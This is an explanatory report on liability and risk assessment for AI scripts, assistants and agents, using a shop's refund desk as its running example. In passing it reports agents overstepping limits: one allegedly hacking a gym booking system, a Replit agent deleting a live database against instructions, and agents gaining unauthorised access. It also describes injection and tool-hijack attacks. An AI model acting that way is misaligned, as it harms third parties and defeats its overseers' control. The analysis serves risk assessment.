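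A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could matter for language models, because their developers would often struggle to explain a particular output.

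If a heating controller turns off its frost protection in January and a burst pipe ruins a family's furniture, the family can claim compensation from the controller's manufacturer under the Directive. They can do so whether a written rule or an AI agent made the change, and they don't have to classify the software.

The system's class may affect later stages of the case. The Directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers remain responsible for updates under their control, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's product can become liable as its manufacturer. A major update after 9 December can also bring an older product under the new rules.

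Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A wrong payment is a purely financial loss, so the Directive wouldn't help a customer who missed out on a refund or a shop that paid too many refunds. Those cases fall under contract law and negligence, which vary between EU countries. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

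### Negligence and the "autonomous AI" defence

To prove negligence, the injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class.

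The user could argue that he asked for a place and never mentioned hacking. The developer could argue that it neither chose the goal nor connected the agent to the gym. If both arguments succeeded, the customer who lost the place would have nobody to claim compensation from.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or point to another person's fault. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, so the statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable.

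AB 316 leaves a gap when several companies' agents contribute to one result. Srinivasan (2026) proposes that legislators choose a rule for dividing liability between their developers. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel arrived, receives a false answer and wrongly refuses a $200 refund. The options would work roughly as follows:

| Rule | Effect if both developers are liable |
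|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The customer can claim the full $200 from either developer, which can then seek a contribution from the other |
| Proportional fault | Each developer pays only its own share, such as $150 and $50 |
| Presumption against the orchestrating agent's developer | The refund agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves that it shouldn't |

All three depend on knowing what each agent did, so Srinivasan also recommends logging every handoff and adopting identity standards that link each agent to its developer.

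A more basic disagreement, which Axios calls a core dispute, is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Under the first option, strict liability, victims do not have to prove what a careful developer would have done. But developers must pay even when no affordable precaution would have prevented the harm, which could discourage useful products.

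Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch holds that AI creates distinctive problems only when a system is complex or benefits third parties, so the law needs targeted changes rather than an overhaul. This is persuasive for the refund desk, where a court could ask ordinary questions about payment limits and supervision, but less so for the fitness class, where it may be unclear what precaution the user should have taken.

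According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from a vehicle's occupant to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. A similar rule for software agents would have the same problem as autonomy certificates, because a shop can change its agent's level of autonomy with one setting. The shop might then protect itself from liability by removing its clerk from the process.

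### Is a user's permission enough for a browser agent?

Website owners may also object to browser agents. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it wouldn't authorise this, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute.

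An earlier case, *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), favoured Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

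The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Comet assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

The Ninth Circuit also held that the assistant couldn't be the one gaining access, because the law applies to persons. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an AI browser.

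The court found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon at all, so it didn't decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. Ropes & Gray warn that the result might be different for an agent that contacts the website from its provider's servers. Two browser agents with the same class, autonomy and permissions could therefore have different legal positions if one runs on the user's computer and the other in a data centre. The description form should record where the agent runs.

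The court left tort claims open and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service, which could expose users to liability instead. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that if anyone is breaking Amazon's conditions, it is the customers, because the conditions on agents are addressed to them. Commenting on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees a difficult trade-off between giving website owners a way to keep out hostile visitors and enforcing every restriction, which could make people accidentally liable through everyday browsing.

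Amazon asked for a rehearing, and the Software & Information Industry Association supported the request. The association argued that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

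The lawsuit continues in the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon alleges that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something the company told the judges. This evidence could matter because the August ruling depended on which computers contacted Amazon.

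Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. For now, if a browser agent works through the user's own browser, the user's permission may protect the agent's developer from liability under the anti-hacking law, but it doesn't require a website to give the agent access.

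### One wrongful $200 refund

Suppose the shop owes $200 to a customer called Ana Silva, and each refund desk sends the money to another customer, Anna Silva. Assume the script's limit is high enough to allow the payment. The script's programmer mistakenly made it match customers by a shortened name. The assistant recommends the wrong account, and the clerk releases the payment. The agent finds both accounts and picks the wrong one.

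In all three cases, the shop still owes Ana $200, because paying the wrong person doesn't normally discharge a debt. The shop can normally ask Anna to return the money, because the law generally requires people to repay money they receive by mistake. She may have a defence if she spent it in good faith. Both rules are well established, and they apply no matter who or what chose the account.

The three cases differ if Anna has disappeared and the shop wants someone else to cover its loss.

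| System | Who answers to Ana | Whom the shop might pursue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund script | The shop | The programmer or software company, if it came from outside | The contract may limit damages, and the shop may have approved the script |
| Refund assistant | The shop | The assistant's vendor | The clerk had the chance to notice the error |
| Refund agent | The shop | The company that supplied the agent | Showing that the agent was below the agreed standard, when any such system makes some errors |

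The shop has the clearest evidence with the script, because anyone can read the faulty line and reproduce the mistake. With the assistant, the vendor will argue that a person was supposed to check each recommendation. The shop's reply could be weaker if it gave the clerk only one minute per case. With the agent, the vendor could use the permission record to show that the shop authorised unattended payments of up to $200, and argue that the shop accepted this risk.

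According to Agent Liability, the usual position is that the business that deployed the agent pays the customer, and the supplier of the underlying language model is liable mainly under its contract with whoever licensed the model. This is a reasonable prediction for a small refund, but the guide cites few authorities, and a court could decide differently on unusual facts.

If Ana sued in California, AB 316 would stop the shop from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. She wouldn't need the statute, because her claim is for a debt. The statute would be more useful if the agent had harmed a stranger, for instance by wrongly telling a courier company that one of its drivers had stolen the parcel.

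### The gap for model developers

The law is much less clear about when a model's developer is liable to people with whom it has no contract. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, Just Security, 2 December 2026) concludes that essential liability gaps remain, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also finds the law inadequate and proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

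The refund desk shows how a gap in liability can arise. Suppose the developer updates its hosted model and the refund agent starts telling customers that they have no right to refunds they are owed, even though the shop has changed nothing. Customers can claim against the shop, but they have no contract with the model's developer. A negligence claim against the developer would be difficult because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers, and the developer can argue that the shop chose the tools, instructions and supervision.

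The shop may not have a contract with the developer either, if it bought the finished agent from another company. It would claim against that company, which might then claim against the developer under a licence that caps damages. Each claim costs money, so the developer may never pay for small losses spread over thousands of shops.

The new Product Liability Directive narrows the liability gap for physical harm because it also covers manufacturers of defective components. A model built into an agent could be such a component. Courts haven't yet decided whether a general-purpose model counts as defective if it works well in most products but fails in one.

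A good argument for putting more liability on developers is that AI's opacity makes it hard for anyone else to detect or repair defects, as the Lawfare article notes. A shop that uses a hosted model to issue refunds, for example, can't retrain it. But the developer doesn't know that the shop set no daily limit on refunds, and only the shop can set one. Making either company pay for all the harm would give the other little reason to be careful.

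## Using the classification in a risk assessment

A shop can estimate what its refund system's mistakes will cost before anyone has grounds for a claim. The system's class mainly helps the shop decide where to look for those mistakes.

### What to check in each class

For a script, the assessor checks the rules and the inputs. Checking the refund script's rules includes finding out whether it pays when the price is exactly $50 or when the price field is blank. Running the script on last year's returns would answer most such questions. A faulty rule fails whenever the same case comes up, so one missed fault can affect hundreds of customers. The inputs need a separate check because a correct rule gives a wrong result if the stock system lists a $490 espresso machine at $49.

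For an assistant, the assessor needs to know how often the advice is wrong and how many of the wrong recommendations the recipient catches. Because of automation bias, the recipient may catch far fewer than a manager expects. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a system's proposals and how quickly they respond. The assessor can use these figures to decide when to test the recipient with wrong advice, but they can't replace that test.

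A risk assessment for an agent needs to cover sequences of actions as well as single actions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) explains that an incident with other AI systems may involve only one input and one output, whereas an incident with an agent unfolds over a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and uses of memory. Agents combine tools and data while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. If the refund agent pays a customer $150, receives an error message because the bank is slow, and pays again, each payment looks correct on its own and the fault is visible only in the sequence.

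The assessor also has to check the agent's permissions and how it can be stopped. Staff should be able to interrupt a run halfway, and they should know what a half-finished run leaves behind, such as a refund that was promised but never paid. Logs have to be kept long enough to be useful. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone recognises a gradual attack.

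### A simple estimate of expected loss

A rough estimate needs four numbers:

```
expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × s
```

N is the number of actions, p is the chance that an action is wrong, c is the share of wrong actions caught before they take effect, and s is the average loss from a wrong action that takes effect.

Suppose a refund desk handles 1,000 refunds a month, 2% of them are wrong, and each wrong refund costs $100. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

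| Deployment | Wrong refunds | Share caught | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a careful clerk | 20 | 80% | $400 |
| Assistant with a hurried clerk | 20 | 10% | $1,800 |
| Agent with no review | 20 | None | $2,000 |

The assistant with a hurried clerk loses nearly as much as the agent, although the two systems belong to different classes.

Careful review saves $1,600 here, or $1.60 per refund. If a clerk costs the shop $24 an hour and spends three minutes on each refund, the review costs $1.20 per refund, so it is only just worth doing. If the error rate were 1% instead of 2%, the review would cost more than it saved.

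That comparison leaves out harm to customers. A wrongly refused refund saves the shop money, so a shop that counted only its own losses would record the mistake as a gain.

Estimating p realistically is often the hardest part because vendors publish little useful information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 products had safety evaluations specific to the agent. A shop may have to estimate p by running its own trial on past complaints.

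If nobody can estimate the numbers, the assessor can rank the risks instead. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes both ranking, which compares scenarios on indicators such as privacy and auditability, and mathematical analysis, which might use an event tree or a simulation. Ranking needs less data, but it can't show whether a clerk's review is worth its cost.

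### When the average misleads

The formula multiplies averages, which works only if reviewers catch expensive mistakes as often as cheap ones. Suppose 18 of the 20 wrong refunds are for $50 and two are for $550, so the average is still $100. A clerk who catches 16 of the small ones and neither of the large ones has caught 80%, but the shop loses $1,200 instead of the $400 the formula gives. This could easily happen if the model and the clerk both miss a forged receipt for an expensive item.

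Mistakes can also share a cause. If refunds go wrong independently, a desk with no review will usually make between 11 and 29 mistakes a month, and its losses will stay fairly close to $2,000. Suppose instead that the only source of mistakes is a faulty model update, which has a 2% chance each month of making every refund wrong. The average loss is still $2,000 a month, but the shop loses nothing in most months and $100,000 in a bad one.

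A spending limit caps the loss without relying on any of these guesses. If the refund agent can pay out at most $2,000 a day and a clerk checks its work once a week, the shop can lose up to $14,000 in payments before the check. Daily checks would reduce that to $2,000.

IMDA describes a stricter arrangement at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation. A cap doesn't control who receives the money or protect against data leaks. Terminal 3 guards against leaks separately, by denying the agent access to salaries and bank details.

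### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 36%. To complete 99% of 20-step tasks without an error, the agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are independent. In practice, errors may cluster in difficult tasks. If one task in ten had a 10% error rate at each step and the other nine had no errors, the average error rate would still be 1% per step, but 91% of tasks would be free of error.

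A task can also succeed despite an error. The refund agent might open the wrong order, notice that the name doesn't match and open the right one. Other errors spread, as in IMDA's example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure and then orders far too much or too little stock. A check is therefore most valuable just before a step that nobody can undo.

Fixed workflows with many model steps have the same problem. But their developers know the order of the steps in advance, so they can at least add a written check after each one.

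### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA issued a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood. The table applies the framework's factors to the refund agent.

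| Factor | Affects | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in the field | Impact | Fairly high, since most refunds are small |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads all orders, including addresses |
| Access to outside systems | Both | Sends money and messages, and reads text from strangers |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Three tools, two of which change something |
| Reversibility | Impact | Limited, since customers may keep the money |
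| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses its own steps |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Moderate |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | The vendor can change the model |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Low, with only one agent |

IMDA describes the list as incomplete and does not weight the factors. The list also omits the number of actions an agent takes, although IMDA discusses speed and volume elsewhere. An agent that pays ten refunds a day could therefore get the same assessment as one that pays ten thousand.

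After the assessment, IMDA advises organisations to limit the agent's tools and data to what its task requires, and to have it follow a set procedure, where one exists, instead of planning every step. Organisations should also be able to take the agent offline and confine the damage, for instance by running its code in a sealed-off environment.

IMDA prefers enforcing limits in software to stating them in a prompt. If the refund agent must never change customer accounts, the shop should withhold the tool for changing them instead of telling the model not to use it.

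One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might turn the factors into decisions. Dayos, which sells business software, scored each type of IT request on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
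| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos considers everything in the top row fully reversible, which seems too generous. The company can reset a password again, but if the agent resets one for an impostor, the impostor could copy an employee's files long before the next audit. An assessor should ask whether people can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

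### The cyber-security agencies' method

Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which instead groups risks by source: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the connections between components, and accountability. The agencies say that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

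In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent. A risk estimate based on how often the agent makes mistakes would not include this risk.

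The agencies are also more cautious than IMDA. They advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. Terminal 3's payroll agent, which IMDA presents as a good example, is hard to reconcile with that advice. Both the agencies and IMDA recommend starting with limited access and extending it gradually.

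For the shop, IMDA's factors are more useful for deciding whether to use an agent, while the agencies' scenarios are better for finding gaps in a permission record, such as a payment login that the agent shares with the clerks.

### Does risk rise as people give up control?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that more risks arise as people give an agent more control. They examined how moving up Hugging Face's ladder affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level, but autonomy can amplify them. For example, an inaccurate model with access to tools may choose the wrong one, and its errors can compound over several steps.

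They find that autonomy brings both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency. They are most concerned about safety. Guardrails cover only what people set them to cover, while an agent that writes and runs its own code can keep creating processes that the guardrails don't cover. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

The evidence comes from earlier research, product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. It supports an argument about which kinds of harm become possible, but doesn't measure how often they occur.

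A system with little autonomy can be riskier than one with a lot. Suppose a hospital assistant recommends drug doses and a nurse decides whether to give them, while an agent in a test environment runs whatever code it writes on dummy data. The agent has far more autonomy, but its worst mistake may waste an afternoon's work. A wrong dose that the nurse misses could kill a patient. IMDA's factors account for this because autonomy affects only the likelihood of a failure, while the field and reversibility affect its impact.

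One of Mitchell and colleagues' own examples illustrates the same point. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for human checks, but the computers had only supplied information, and they were dangerous because of what people might have done in response.

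Mitchell and colleagues' claim is most convincing for comparing versions of one system in one setting. If the hospital removed the nurse and connected the assistant to a drug pump, nobody would catch a wrong dose. The claim is much less useful for ranking different systems in different places.

The test environment is low-risk only if it confines the agent. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

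### What incident records show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence by type of system. It catalogues 487 publicly reported events from 2022 to September 2026. It labels each event by the autonomy the system exercised at the time, regardless of how the system was marketed, and separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible.

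In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. The share of these involving real harm rises steeply with autonomy, but most of the increase disappears when the records are split by how the event became public.

| Autonomy in the event | All records with real harm | Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
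| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 1 of 76 | 6 of 7 |
| Needed approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0 of 23 | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 0 of 117 | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 2 of 26 | 30 of 33 |

Most of the assistant records describe weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was harmed. More than half of the fully autonomous records describe attacks or failures in real use, which people tend to report because something went wrong. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pattern doesn't show an effect of autonomy. Nobody knows how many assistants and agents ran without incident, so the registry can't be used to calculate a failure rate for either.

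Advice can also cause harm. In another 36 of the registry's records, a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those involved real harm. Bad advice that nobody followed would rarely be reported, so these figures don't show that advice is more dangerous than action.

It also contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of them with real harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. An assessment limited to attacks would miss such failures. The case also supports IMDA's preference for access controls, because an agent without permission to delete the database could not have done so, even if it misread or ignored an instruction.

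The second reviewer could see the first reviewer's decisions, so the registry doesn't measure how well independent reviewers would agree on the labels. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### Two assessments with the wrong label

Some companies use a system's grade to decide how closely to examine it. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, sends systems with little agency through a light review and escalates the most agentic ones to specialists. A wrong grade can therefore change how closely a system is examined, as well as the estimated loss.

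Suppose a vendor sells the workflow that summarises complaints under the name "refund agent". The workflow can't pay anyone, and a clerk who reads the original complaints catches 80% of the mistakes, so the expected loss is $400 a month. An assessor who trusts the name would assume that it pays customers unattended and estimate a loss of $2,000 a month. The shop might then buy an emergency stop for payments that it doesn't need, or reject a useful product.

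Now suppose a "refund assistant" schedules payments for 5 pm unless a clerk cancels them. The assessor estimates a loss of $400, assuming a clerk approves each payment. But on most days nobody opens the queue, and clerks cancel only 5% of the wrong payments, so the expected loss is $1,900. The shop may also have set no daily limit, because it thought an assistant couldn't spend money. This underestimate is likely to last longer than the overestimate, because nobody has a reason to recheck a low score.

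### When permissions and setting predict risk better

A system's permissions and setting are better predictors than its class of how much it could lose or whom it could hurt, as the refund agent's payment limit and the rule-based trading program showed.

The setting includes who can reach the system. Stability Solutions, a data company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents internally with wide access to company information. It judged an agent that answers questions from the public to be riskier, even though the internal agents could do far more, because outsiders might manipulate it. The company gave the public agent a restricted set of data and had employees vet incoming messages.

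A system's class is more informative when the systems being compared have the same permissions and setting. Suppose a refund script and a refund agent can each pay up to $200, and a fraudster adds "the manager has already approved this" to a complaint. The script's behaviour doesn't change, because none of its rules refer to that text. The agent might pay, and a tester can't try every sentence that might lead it to pay.
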